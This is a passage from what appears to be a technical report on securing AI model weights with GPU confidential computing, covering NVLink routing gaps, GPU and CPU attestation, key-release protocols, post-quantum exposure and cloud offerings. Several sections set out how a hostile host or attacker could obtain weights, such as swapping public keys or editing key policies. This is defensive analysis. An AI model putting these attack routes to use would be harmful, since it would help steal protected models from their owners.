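The researchers tested larger partitions less. Two four-GPU VMs started side by side and their GPUs passed attestation, but the researchers couldn't run any computation on them because of a software problem. With eight GPUs, they could only confirm the layout, because the host's Fabric Manager kept outdated information about the partitions. They also didn't test the collective operations that GPUs use to combine results, or compare NVLink's speed with CC mode on and off. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs.

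Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai filled part of this gap a month later. They ran models, including one with 397 billion weights, across eight B200s in a confidential VM with NVLink encryption on, and also trained two smaller models. Eight-GPU confidential serving therefore works, at least on the B200. They studied only its speed and assumed the security guarantee holds. NVIDIA has published results for the same 397-billion-weight model on a B300 server. At one byte per weight, that model must have used at least two GPUs.

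CC mode blocks multicast, in which a switch copies one GPU's message to several others. A likely reason is that each pair of GPUs has its own encryption key, so only one of the recipients could read a copied message. Software that relies on multicast has to use another method.

### The Fabric Manager gap

On NVIDIA's servers, a program called Fabric Manager sets which GPUs may exchange data by writing routing tables into the NVSwitches. OpenNebula, which makes cloud-management software, describes how this works when several customers share a server. A service VM on the host runs Fabric Manager and controls the switches. Customers' VMs get only GPUs and can't see the switches.

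Yin and Wang point out that this leaves a gap in what the model owner can check. The owner can verify the confidential VM and each GPU's mode and attestation report. The VM can also see which GPUs it has and whether the NVLink network reports a healthy status. But the attestation does not identify the copy of Fabric Manager that the host is running, its configuration, or the routing tables in the switches. A host that modified any of these could still present valid reports.

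Neither study tested what a hostile host could do with this control, so the following is inferred from the design. If the host reprogrammed the switches to copy traffic to its own GPU, that GPU would receive ciphertext, provided the genuine GPUs encrypted the traffic with keys known only to them. Under the same condition, a recording device on the link would also capture ciphertext. The host would still learn how much data the GPUs exchange and when, and it could block traffic and stop the service.

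If the host could insert its own GPU into the key exchange, it could read the data and re-encrypt it for the real destination. To prevent this, each GPU must confirm that its partner is one the model owner has attested. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper states that Blackwell encrypts NVLink but doesn't explain how the GPUs agree on keys or authenticate each other. Those steps matter more for the secrecy of the weights than whether the routing tables are correct.

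If NVLink encryption includes an authentication tag and a message counter, as the PCIe encryption does, the GPUs would reject altered or replayed data. Asad and Grunseid describe the NVLink traffic as integrity-protected but didn't test this. A host that could alter the traffic undetected could corrupt the model's answers, though that alone wouldn't give it the weights.

If the key exchange is sound, encryption probably limits the damage from hostile routing to disruption and some leakage through traffic patterns. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and moving Fabric Manager into a service VM that can be attested. Until those changes are made, a confidential VM with several Blackwell GPUs depends on the host to route traffic between them, a dependence that a single-GPU VM doesn't have.

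### Rack-scale systems

The three-trillion-weight model in the example needs 11 B300s, more than one server holds. NVIDIA's rack-scale systems avoid this limit by connecting 72 GPUs through NVLink. One of them, the GB300 NVL72, uses Blackwell GPUs and has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory if each GPU has as much as a B300. Fabric Manager also handles routing and partitions in this system, according to NVIDIA's release notes, so who runs it matters for the whole rack.

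The GB300's Grace CPU created another problem. It is an Arm design, so it has neither Intel TDX nor AMD SEV-SNP. It also doesn't support CCA, Arm's equivalent, because NVIDIA finished Grace's design before Arm had fully settled CCA, according to a reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* The VM-based protection described so far therefore has no obvious counterpart on these racks. However, a reply in another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, suggested that the small GB10 chip was the only Grace-Blackwell product without confidential computing.

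NVIDIA announced support for the Grace Blackwell NVL72 on 21 October 2026, along with a new option called Confidential Bare Metal. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, says this option lets frontier developers run their own software on dedicated servers in someone else's data centre. Google Cloud extended its support to machines built on the GB300 NVL72 at the same time.

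A bare-metal server runs the customer's software directly, without the host's hypervisor. This may be how NVIDIA works around Grace's lack of CCA, since there is no hypervisor to keep out. But the host still owns the building and the server's management hardware, and the weights may pass through the CPU's memory before they reach the GPUs. NVIDIA states on its product page that the bare-metal option keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary, but doesn't specify there what protects the CPU's memory on a Grace system.

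The next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, has confidential computing in its CPUs as well. According to its product page, one security domain covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts every bus. NVIDIA announced the system in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start offering it in the second half of the year. NVIDIA now says the platform's chips are in full production.

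The only evidence for protection at this scale is still NVIDIA's own description. The October announcement added two eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 processors to the supported hardware, but the news report doesn't list Vera Rubin NVL72 among the additions. NVIDIA's list of hardware for confidential containers includes no 72-GPU rack of either generation. Nobody has yet published a test of a rack-scale confidential system comparable to the published tests of eight-GPU servers.

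### Traffic between servers and the trusted device path

NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* specifies that an NVLink partition can't extend beyond one group of GPUs joined by the same switches. A developer who needs more GPUs than one group contains has to send data over the data-centre network. Some services also process prompts on one set of servers and generate answers on another, so they have to pass large amounts of working data between the two.

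AI clusters normally move data between servers with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards read and write the machines' memory without involving the CPU. In confidential computing (CC) mode, the network card is an outside device and can't read the GPU's protected memory. The safe route is for the GPU to encrypt the data and send it to the confidential VM, which encrypts it again for the network. The receiving server then reverses the process. This should keep the data secret, but the VM-to-GPU link moved only about 10 GB/s per GPU in Asad and Grunseid's tests. They expect traffic between servers to be harder in CC mode, but neither they nor Yin and Wang measured it.

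To fix this, NVIDIA plans to replace the staging buffer with a trusted device path, a direct connection between the VM and the GPU. The path relies on the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard that lets a confidential VM verify a PCIe device before admitting it to the trusted environment. A companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. NVIDIA calls the GPU's support for these standards TEE-IO. A network card that supported them could in principle join the VM and GPU in the trusted environment, which would make protected RDMA possible.

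Every component on the path has to support TDISP, including the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them. Yin and Wang wrote in May 2026 that TDISP was not yet in the standard software that operators run, and Asad and Grunseid's B200s were still using staging buffers in June.

TDISP would not close the Fabric Manager gap by itself, because it verifies devices on PCIe and the routing tables are in the NVLink switches. Yin and Wang include it only as an eventual part of the solution.

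## How attestation decides whether the weights are decrypted

CC mode protects the weights only if it is enabled on a genuine GPU attached to a confidential VM that runs the right software. The host controls every message that leaves the machine, so the model owner relies on attestation to confirm these conditions before releasing the decryption key. The GPU and the CPU each produce evidence, and the owner needs both.

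### The GPU's identity

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret Device Identity Key into fuses on each GPU. The key is unique to the chip and can't be changed. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the GPU combines this key at startup with measurements of its early firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so a GPU running altered firmware can't sign with the original firmware's key.

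The owner still needs evidence that the attestation key belongs to an NVIDIA GPU. A chain of five certificates, each a signed statement of who holds a key, connects the attestation key to NVIDIA.

| Certificate | Whose key signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This GPU's identity key | GPU |
| Device Identity | NVIDIA's provisioning authority | GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority named in the Model certificate | Driver |
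| Model | NVIDIA's root authority | Driver |
| Root | Itself | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The verifier is the program that checks the evidence. It replaces the root certificate because an attacker who had tampered with the driver could create a fake root certificate, sign four matching certificates beneath it, and pass off software as an NVIDIA GPU.

The verifier then checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. Revocation matters more here than for a website, whose certificate expires within about a year. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for a server with Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs' certificates expire on 31 December 9999. If someone extracts a GPU's keys, its certificate stays valid until NVIDIA discovers the theft and revokes the certificate.

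### The GPU's report and NVIDIA's reference values

If the chain is sound, the verifier requests the attestation report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU card).

To check a hash, the verifier needs the value it should have. NVIDIA publishes these values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, with separate files for the driver and the VBIOS. The verifier reads the two version identifiers from the report, downloads the matching files, checks their signatures and certificates, and compares the records in the report with the permitted values. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

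This comparison doesn't by itself catch outdated firmware. The verifier downloads the reference values for whichever version the GPU reports, so an old release with a known flaw can still match. To address this, NVIDIA revokes the certificates for bad releases. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked status means that the driver or VBIOS is no longer usable and the customer must switch versions. The attestation results include the version numbers, so an owner who doesn't want to wait for NVIDIA can set a minimum version in its own rules.

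The "driver" measurements have a misleading name. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported loading a modified build of NVIDIA's kernel driver and being surprised that the GPU still passed attestation. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but doesn't check the driver itself.

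That gap is serious if the owner checks only the GPU's report. The driver negotiates the session keys that encrypt the weights on their way to the GPU, and a modified driver could write those keys into memory that the host can read. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of an H100 on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, warns of the same risk and concludes that the CPU's side of the attestation must cover the driver.

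### The CPU's report on the VM

The CPU reports on the confidential VM. CENSUS tested Intel's version, TDX; AMD's SEV-SNP has its own report for the same purpose. In TDX, the VM first asks the CPU for a local report, which only other software on the same machine can check. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for proving how someone trained or ran a model, explains how this report becomes evidence for a remote party. The CPU adds a code that depends on the report's contents, and the hypervisor carries the report to a quoting enclave, a small Intel program in its own TEE. The enclave checks the code, which no longer matches if the hypervisor has changed the report, and signs a new version of the report called a quote.

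CENSUS identified these fields of the quote as the critical ones:

- MRSEAM is a hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that enforces the VM's isolation.
- MRTD is a hash of the VM's initial contents, typically its boot firmware.
- RTMR0 to RTMR3 are four registers that accumulate hashes of what the VM loads while it boots and runs.
- REPORTDATA is a 64-byte space that the VM fills in itself.

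The quote also shows whether the VM allows debugging. The owner must refuse a VM that does, because the host could use the debugging functions to read its memory.

To use these fields, the owner has to know the right values in advance. CENSUS tested whether this is practical by building a VM image from a standard Ubuntu release, predicting its measurements and comparing them with a live quote. RTMR1 matched exactly. CENSUS could also reproduce MRTD with a tool from Google, but Google doesn't publish the source code of the firmware that MRTD measures. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from public source code and got the same hash as Intel's signed version, but found no way to do that for the TDX module. The owner can therefore confirm that a machine loaded a particular file, but still has to trust Google about what the firmware contains and Intel about what the TDX module contains.

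A launch measurement also can't cover software that arrives later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem on servers that run many containers inside one confidential VM. The attestation report covers the VM's system software but not the containers, because nobody knows at launch which ones will run. Two containers on the same VM therefore have the same attestation, and either could request the other's secrets. If the host can choose which containers run there, it could start its own container and use it to request the key to the weights.

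Confidential AI derives an identity for each container and binds it into the attestation report. An owner who needs the VM for only one model can more simply put the serving software in the measured image and allow nothing else to run. The disk must be measured as well as the kernel. The Linux feature dm-verity can do this by checking each disk block against a hash fixed in advance, which would also catch a modified NVIDIA driver.

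### Joining the two reports

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report prove little unless they are linked. CENSUS linked them through the VM's web server. The server created a key pair and a certificate, and the VM put a hash of that certificate in REPORTDATA. The client checked the CPU's quote first, then requested the GPU's results over a connection secured with the same certificate. This showed that the GPU evidence came through the VM the client had just checked.

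Chantasantitam and colleagues include the GPU's attestation result in the data that goes into REPORTDATA, so the CPU's signature also covers that result. The owner still relies on the VM's measured software to request attestation from the GPU it is actually using. A host with physical access might be able to forge or borrow reports, which a later section covers.

Intel's online Trust Authority service offers a ready-made combined check. The client sends both kinds of evidence in one request. Intel checks the CPU's quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, and returns a single signed token with both results. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, enough for a model spread over a whole server, but the check does not cover the NVLink routing tables. CENSUS could not get the combined check to work on Google Cloud in April 2025 and joined the reports by hand. A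 May 2026 draft standard by Xia, Yu and others, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, proposes a common format for the combined result on Azure.

### From encrypted file to running model

NVIDIA has a design guide, last updated in June 2026, for model developers whose customers run the model on their own servers. The same protocol works in a cloud, where the host takes the customer's place. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, and the details of how the key is delivered come from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

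1. The owner encrypts the weights and uploads the encrypted file to the host's storage. The key goes into a key service that the owner controls.
2. The owner builds a hardened VM image with the serving software, NVIDIA's driver and a program that collects evidence. The image contains no secrets, because an attacker could extract them by taking it apart. The owner records the measurements that the image should produce and writes a policy listing the hardware and software that may receive the key.
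3. The host sets up the server's firmware, turns on CC mode, assigns the GPUs and launches the image.
4. The VM generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and contacts the verifier. The verifier answers with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
5. The VM collects the CPU's quote and the GPU's report. Both include the nonce, and the quote also vouches for the temporary public key.
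6. The verifier checks both reports against the reference values and the owner's policy.
7. The key service confirms the result, encrypts the weight key with the VM's public key and sends it.
8. The VM recovers the weight key with its private key, which has never left protected memory. It fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them and loads them onto the GPU over the encrypted path.
9. The server starts accepting users' requests.

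The host launches the VM in step 3 and carries the messages in steps 4 to 7. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the operator as responsible for launch and availability, but not trusted with unencrypted weights or their keys. The host can refuse to deliver a message, but copying all of them would give it only signed reports and a key it can't decrypt.

Each check blocks a different way of cheating, and an owner who leaves one out may not notice that anything is wrong.

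| Missing check | What the host could do |
|---|---|
| GPU certificate chain | Present a program that imitates a GPU and collects the weights |
| Revocation | Use a GPU whose keys have leaked, or firmware that NVIDIA has withdrawn |
| GPU measurements and mode | Leave CC mode off, or run firmware with a known flaw |
| CPU quote's signature | Run an ordinary VM and read its memory |
| VM measurements | Run its own software in a genuine confidential VM and print the key |
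| Debug status | Read the VM's memory with the processor's debugging functions |
| Nonce | Submit an old report from a machine that has since changed |
| Link to the VM's public key | Forward a genuine report but attach the host's own public key |

The last check in the table is the easiest to overlook, because it can fail even when every signature and measurement is correct. Without it, the host could forward a valid report from an unmodified VM, substitute its own public key, and have the key service encrypt the weight key so that the host can decrypt it.

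That link also limits what the host gains from replaying an old report. The key service would encrypt the weight key for the VM that produced the report, so the host would also need that VM's private key. The host might have the private key if it had kept an old VM running and broken into it. The nonce prevents this attack because the old report contains the wrong nonce.

The VM should also check the GPU before using it. CENSUS found that the GPU's attestation report doesn't include the mark NVIDIA's driver uses to determine that a GPU is ready for work, so a remote owner can't tell from that report whether the VM did the check first. The owner has to build the check into the VM image and rely on the CPU's measurement of the image.

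### Who has to be honest

Attestation replaces trust in the host's claims with trust in other parties. The *Security Model* for the encrypted hosting service of Cohere, a language-model developer, lists four: the CPU and its firmware, the GPU and its firmware, Intel Trust Authority, and the process that builds the VM image. The owner of the weights also has to trust the service that stores the key.

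NVIDIA issues the GPU's certificates, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and decides what to revoke. It could certify a fake GPU, and the owner of the weights couldn't tell. Intel has similar power over the CPU's signed report, called a quote. CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a machine's quotes, so it could sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, and advises customers to check the measurements themselves and not rely only on Intel's verdict. This check protects well against a mistake in Intel's service, but not against Intel itself, which could put the expected measurements in a forged quote.

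An owner who accepts a "pass" from an online verification service without looking at the evidence trusts the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found and reported a bug in Intel's service during its tests, so even an honest verifier can fail. The owner should at least check the token's signature and compare its nonce and measurements with the original quote.

NVIDIA recommends its own attestation service, which it runs in an attested enclave in the cloud, and the title of its *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks the service above the alternatives. A verifier on the owner's machines gives the owner more control, but the owner still depends on NVIDIA. Intel's local verifier for GPUs gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA and avoids only the live request for a verdict. That helps during an outage of NVIDIA's service, when Intel's standard check returns an error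 instead of a token and an owner who requires the token can't start new servers.

An attacker who controls the key service's administrator account can change the rules for releasing the key, so they don't need to defeat the TEE. NVIDIA lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats the design doesn't cover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example on Amazon's cloud that doesn't involve a GPU. An attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key encrypts them, and edits the key's policy to allow themselves to use it.

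They compare three places to keep the key:

- In the cloud's own key service, which is the easiest to set up and may already support attestation, but leaves the key exposed to a policy edit like the one in the Amazon example.
- In a key service on a machine that belongs to the owner. The host can't edit its policy, but the owner has to build the service securely, connect it over an outside network and write code that checks attestations correctly.
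- Inside the TEE itself, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations for its two highest security levels as requiring this option. It is difficult to build, since a confidential VM may have no secure permanent storage. One workaround is to keep a VM running all the time and hold the keys in its memory.

CENSUS considers a variant in which the VM creates its own key and seals it with a virtual security chip, so that only the same VM in the same state can recover the key. This removes the need for an outside service, but the owner can no longer withdraw access, even after discovering that someone has broken into the VM.

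Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key, and keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load weights. Keeping it offline suits a model that runs on a few servers for months, but is less practical for a popular model whose servers start and stop all the time.

The host should not run the verifier or the key service. A host-run verifier could approve an unprotected VM, and a host-run key service could release the key without the verifier's approval. The hardware's reports would still be accurate, but only the host would be checking them. NVIDIA therefore instructs customers who use confidential containers to set up both services in a trusted environment. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also places the key service outside the VM and treats the cloud provider as untrusted. The next section covers the attestation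 services that Azure and Google offer.

The owner has to trust whoever builds the image, because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't reveal what the program does. If the owner writes and compiles everything in the image, it has to trust only its own build system and the outside code it includes. If the host supplies part of the software, the owner also has to confirm that the compiled program matches the source code it inspected. The most reliable way to do this is a reproducible build, in which the owner and the host compile the same source and get identical files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that build systems are an attractive target. They cite a 2016 security talk which showed that the tools for building one kind of enclave were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

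### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each developer that follows this protocol has had to write its own policy and checks. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for these policies and checks, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the manifest lets a developer specify the conditions under which other people's machines may decrypt its weights. OPAQUE intended it for customers who want to run a model on infrastructure they control, including national clouds, but the technical problem is the same when the infrastructure belongs to a hyperscaler.

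The VM requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The CPU's attestation, along with the GPU's if the policy requires it, ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a key for delivering the weight key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness. If they pass, it encrypts the weight key so that only that VM can decrypt it. The developer can later withdraw access, which stops the next launch, but a VM that has already decrypted the weights keeps them until it shuts down or its own software deletes them.

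OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate Intel and AMD confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the VM's side in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The standard comes with 91 conformance tests, which use made-up certificate roots and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. Passing all 91 shows that an implementation follows the protocol's logic, but a developer has to test it on real hardware to find out whether it would reject a fake GPU.

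The specification is still a developer preview, so it has mainly been useful so far as a shared description of the checks. It also can't fix a weakness in the evidence. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key.

### What a passed check leaves open

If every signature is genuine and every measurement matches, the owner knows that an approved image started on an approved type of hardware with the right settings. The image may still have flaws. NVIDIA's design guide excludes vulnerable serving software inside the VM from the threats it covers, which is a concern because that software has to process requests from strangers. If a malicious request let an attacker run code in the VM, they could read the weights and send them out. The launch measurements would still match, because the CPU took them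 before the attacker changed the program.

The evidence also doesn't include a location. NVIDIA's certificates identify a chip, but the chip can't detect which building it is in. Intel's sample results list a separate identifier for each GPU, so an owner could ask the host for the identifiers of the GPUs in a particular data centre and refuse keys to any others. This would stop the host from using an unlisted GPU by mistake, but the host could still move a listed one or give the owner a false list.

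Attestation doesn't show who has physical access to the server. The report would be the same for a machine in a locked cage and for one on a laboratory bench with its cover off. A probe on a memory module doesn't alter any firmware, so it doesn't change the measurements. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a formal verification tool to check that their attestation protocol meets its security goals, but their proof assumes that nobody taps the memory bus or swaps the GPU. An owner who is worried about the host's own technicians needs separate evidence of the building's physical security.

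### Signature algorithms and quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could break most of the signature and key-exchange methods in use today, including those based on elliptic curves. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper doesn't cover the details of algorithms, so the best evidence on NVIDIA's signatures comes from related hardware. NVIDIA lists ECDSA on the P-384 curve, with the SHA-384 hash function, for the components of its switch systems, including the NVSwitch. NVIDIA (2025) gives the same curve and hash for its network devices. A certificate reproduced on a wiki of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, uses ECDSA with SHA-384 to sign reference values. The GPUs very probably use the same combination. CENSUS reports that Intel's quoting enclave, on the CPU, also signs with an elliptic-curve key.

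None of these signature methods is post-quantum. The driver and the GPU agree on their session keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which a quantum computer could break too.

The signatures are the less urgent problem because an attacker would need a working quantum computer at the time of the attestation to forge one. Breaking the signature on an old report reveals nothing about the weights. Replacing the signature method could be slow, though, because the GPU's identity key is fixed in the chip.

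The key exchange is exposed earlier, because a host can record traffic now and decrypt it years later. The host can copy the encrypted weights from the staging buffer, along with the messages that set up the session. With a quantum computer, it could then work out the shared secret, derive the session keys and decrypt the recording without breaking AES-256, which encrypts the weights.

Delivery of the weight key has the same weakness if it uses ordinary public-key encryption. The host would need to record far less in this case, only one key delivery, because it already stores the encrypted weight file. The owner can fix this without NVIDIA's help by using a post-quantum method between the VM and the key service, but can't change how the GPU and the driver agree on their keys. How much this matters depends on whether anyone will still want today's weights by the time a quantum computer can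 break the encryption.

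## What Azure and Google Cloud offer, and which layers they still control

A model owner who rents from a hyperscaler can use only the machines it offers, and the hyperscaler supplies some of the software on them. Both facts affect whether the key-release protocol keeps the weights from the hyperscaler.

### The instances on sale

In March 2023, a Microsoft employee posting as antdl (2023) wrote in *Unlocking the potential of Privacy-Preserving AI with Azure Confidential Computing* that model providers would be able to verify that an inference service's operator can't extract the weights. The post also described attaching several GPUs, joined by NVLink, to one confidential VM. Microsoft opened a preview that November, and NVIDIA later announced general availability in two Azure regions, East US 2 and West Europe.

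Microsoft's product is narrower than the post suggested. Microsoft lists a single family of confidential GPU machines, which pairs AMD SEV-SNP processors with the H100. It comes in one size, with one GPU and 94 GB of GPU memory.

Google Cloud sells two types of confidential GPU machine. According to Google Cloud's release notes, the A3 machine, with an H100 and Intel TDX, entered preview in April 2025 and went on general sale that July. The G4 machine, with a Blackwell RTX PRO 6000, followed in August 2026.

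| | Azure NCC40ads H100 v5 | Google a3-highgpu-1g | Google g4-standard-48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | One H100, 94 GB | One H100, 80 GB | One RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB |
| CPU technology | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | AMD SEV |
| Where | East US 2 and West Europe at launch | Three zones: Iowa, Ohio, the Netherlands | 36 zones in Asia, Europe and the US |
| Status | Generally available | Generally available | Generally available |

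None of these one-GPU machines can hold a leading model. *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*, a page on the price tracker CloudPrice, estimates that a 32-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight would use 76 GB of the Azure machine's 94 GB of GPU memory. Developers can't split a larger model across several of Google's machines, because Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out clustering them for such work.

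A very large customer may be able to get more than the cloud providers publicly offer. For example, NVIDIA has announced that Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute service to NVIDIA hardware in Google's cloud.

Google's rental terms are a further obstacle for a service that has to run all day. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists only two ways to rent the confidential A3. "Spot" machines are spare capacity that Google can take back at short notice. "Flex-start" requests wait in a queue, and the machines then run for a limited time. Customers can't reserve a confidential A3 in advance, but they can reserve a G4 or rent one on demand.

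Neither Google machine supports live migration, which moves a running VM to another server without stopping it. When Google services the hardware, the VM stops and loses its keys, so the model owner must release the weight key again. Google also instructs customers to enable CC mode on the GPU after creating the instance.

VPSBenchmarks' *NC40ads H100 v5 GPU Plan by Microsoft Azure* lists Azure's non-confidential single-H100 machine at $6.98 an hour, or about $61,000 a year. That price is the baseline for judging a quote for the confidential version.

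### The older AMD technology in the G4

The G4 has the newest GPU of the three machines and the weakest CPU-side protection. Its AMD processor is recent but uses plain SEV, AMD's oldest VM encryption technology.

Plain SEV encrypts the VM's memory but doesn't stop the hypervisor from changing which physical memory the VM sees at a given address, or from restoring an old copy of an encrypted page. A hostile host could use this to make software in the VM read from the wrong place and send out data it should keep private. AMD added protection against this tampering in SEV-SNP.

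Unlike plain SEV, SEV-SNP also lets a running VM request a signed report from the processor at any time. On its SEV machines, Google instead provides attestation through a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the security chip that records what a computer loads as it boots. Google runs that software, so the model owner would be relying on Google to certify that Google can't read the VM.

Google Cloud's announcement describes the G4 as having "robust hardware-based security" and quotes a customer, Vertebrae, that wants hardware-signed attestation for both the CPU and the GPU. The GPU can provide this, but an owner worried about Google needs to know whose key signs the CPU's evidence. The G4 may be a reasonable way to protect data from other tenants and some attackers inside the host, but the A3 is stronger for protecting weights that Google itself might want.

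### Microsoft's code inside the Azure VM

A confidential VM keeps out the hypervisor, but the cloud host may have written some of the software that runs inside it. Azure's confidential VMs contain a layer of Microsoft software called a paravisor, which sits between the hypervisor and the customer's operating system. It handles SEV-SNP so that an ordinary operating system can run with few changes. SEV-SNP divides a VM into privilege levels, and the paravisor runs at the highest, which lets it read anything the customer's software can read.

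Azure's virtual TPM runs inside the paravisor, which protects it from the hypervisor and means that attestation takes two steps. AMD's processor signs a report that covers Microsoft's paravisor, and the virtual TPM then signs a record of the kernel and other software that the customer's VM loaded. The model owner therefore relies on Microsoft's code for an accurate record of what the VM is running. A malicious paravisor could report an approved image while running a different one, or copy the weight key when it arrived.

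*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Biderman, Narayan and Ré at Stanford, describes a private chat service built on an Azure H100. The researchers wanted users to have to trust only their own computers and the chipmakers, NVIDIA and AMD. They checked the signed reports from both chips and compared the VM with a hash computed in advance, but they acknowledged that their demonstration still required trust in Azure because the machine ran closed-source VM code. They argued that security against the provider requires an operating system the user trusts and either VM code that anyone can inspect or the user's own virtualisation software.

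The original argument was about users' prompts, but it applies equally to weights because the same privileged code can read both. Better hardware wouldn't fix the problem, since a measurement of the paravisor can't show whether the paravisor leaks keys.

Microsoft moved towards the first remedy in October 2024, when it published the source code of a newer paravisor, OpenHCL. Published code helps a model owner only if the build is reproducible, and in 2025 Biderman and colleagues still described the code on their Azure machine as closed.

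Even a closed layer gives the owner some protection if they require its hash to match a fixed value. A rogue administrator who swapped in a modified paravisor would change the measurement, and the key service would refuse to release the key. Microsoft itself could put hostile code into an official release, but it would then have to ship that code to other customers too, or explain to the owner why one machine needs an unfamiliar version. This raises the risk of getting caught, but the theft remains possible.

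Microsoft's promise fits the narrower reading. Its *Preview* (2023) notice offered better protection against access by the hypervisor and "other host management code", and so against "unauthorized operator access". The notice didn't address code that Microsoft places inside the VM.

### Google's firmware and the customer's image

Google's A3 has no equivalent of the paravisor. Google supplies the virtual firmware, which starts the VM and then hands over to the customer's operating system. The customer can't replace that firmware and, as on Azure, can identify it by its hash but can't read its source code. This is a smaller exposure than the paravisor because most of the firmware's work ends when the operating system starts, though malicious firmware could plant something that persists.

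The virtual TPM matters less on the A3 than on the other two machines. Google runs it outside the VM, so an owner who distrusts Google can't rely on the TPM's records. The owner can check the RTMR registers in the TDX quote instead.

Both clouds let customers supply their own VM image, which is the best opportunity to remove the host's software. The stock images on both contain a guest agent, a program that carries out the cloud's management instructions. Google's agent can create user accounts and install login keys received from outside the VM, and Azure's can install and run extensions with full administrator rights. In a confidential VM, these functions give the host a way to log in without touching the encrypted memory, and the measurements would look normal because the agent is part of the approved image. A model owner should leave the agent out or disable these functions before measuring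 the image.

An owner who uses a stripped-down custom image may have to fix driver problems itself. For GPUs on the A3, Google recommends one Ubuntu image family and one family of its own container-focused operating system. It doesn't officially support others, even those marked as compatible with TDX.

The host is also still responsible for updating the firmware beneath the VM. Google's release notes list four vulnerabilities between October 2025 and August 2026 in the processors or firmware behind its confidential VMs, two of them in Intel's TDX firmware. Google decides when to install each fix. The CPU's report includes the firmware version, so the owner can refuse to release a key to a machine with an old version, but can't force Google to update it.

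Maintenance has occasionally broken attestation. In October 2025 a firmware update changed the format of SEV-SNP reports, and Google warned that programs written for the earlier format might stop working. The previous summer, remote attestation didn't work on Google's TDX and SEV-SNP machines with two newly released versions of Linux. When attestation fails, the model's owner has to either turn away customers or release the key without checking the machine, which defeats the purpose of attestation.

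### The clouds' verifiers and key stores

Microsoft and Google also offer to check VMs for the developer. Microsoft's Azure Attestation examines the evidence from a VM and issues a signed token. Azure's key services can hold the weight key and release it only to a VM with a suitable token. Google offers a similar pair, Google Cloud Attestation and its key-management service. These products save the developer a good deal of work and protect against a single dishonest technician who can't change the attestation or key service.

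Key-release services don't protect against the company that runs them. Storing the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for keys, makes the key harder to copy, but that company still decides whether to release it.

Google Cloud acknowledges in its marketing that customers in regulated industries may need an attestation provider separate from the infrastructure provider. For these customers, it added support for Intel's Trust Authority as an outside verifier. It lists that support for confidential VMs on the C3 family, which has no GPUs.

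An owner doesn't have to use any of these services. On the Azure H100 machine and the A3, software inside the VM can collect the raw evidence and send it to a verifier on the owner's premises, and the owner can keep the key there too.

| Layer | Azure H100 VM | Google A3 VM | Can the owner replace it? | Can the owner check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Microsoft | Google, closed source | No | By hash |
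| Privileged layer inside the VM | Microsoft's paravisor | None | No | By hash; by source only if a rebuild matches |
| Virtual TPM | Inside the paravisor | Run by Google outside the VM | No, but TDX's registers can stand in for it on the A3 | Only through the paravisor on Azure |
| VM image | Stock or customer's own | Stock or customer's own | Yes | Yes, if the owner builds it |
| Verifier | Azure Attestation | Google Cloud Attestation | Yes | Yes, with the owner's own verifier |
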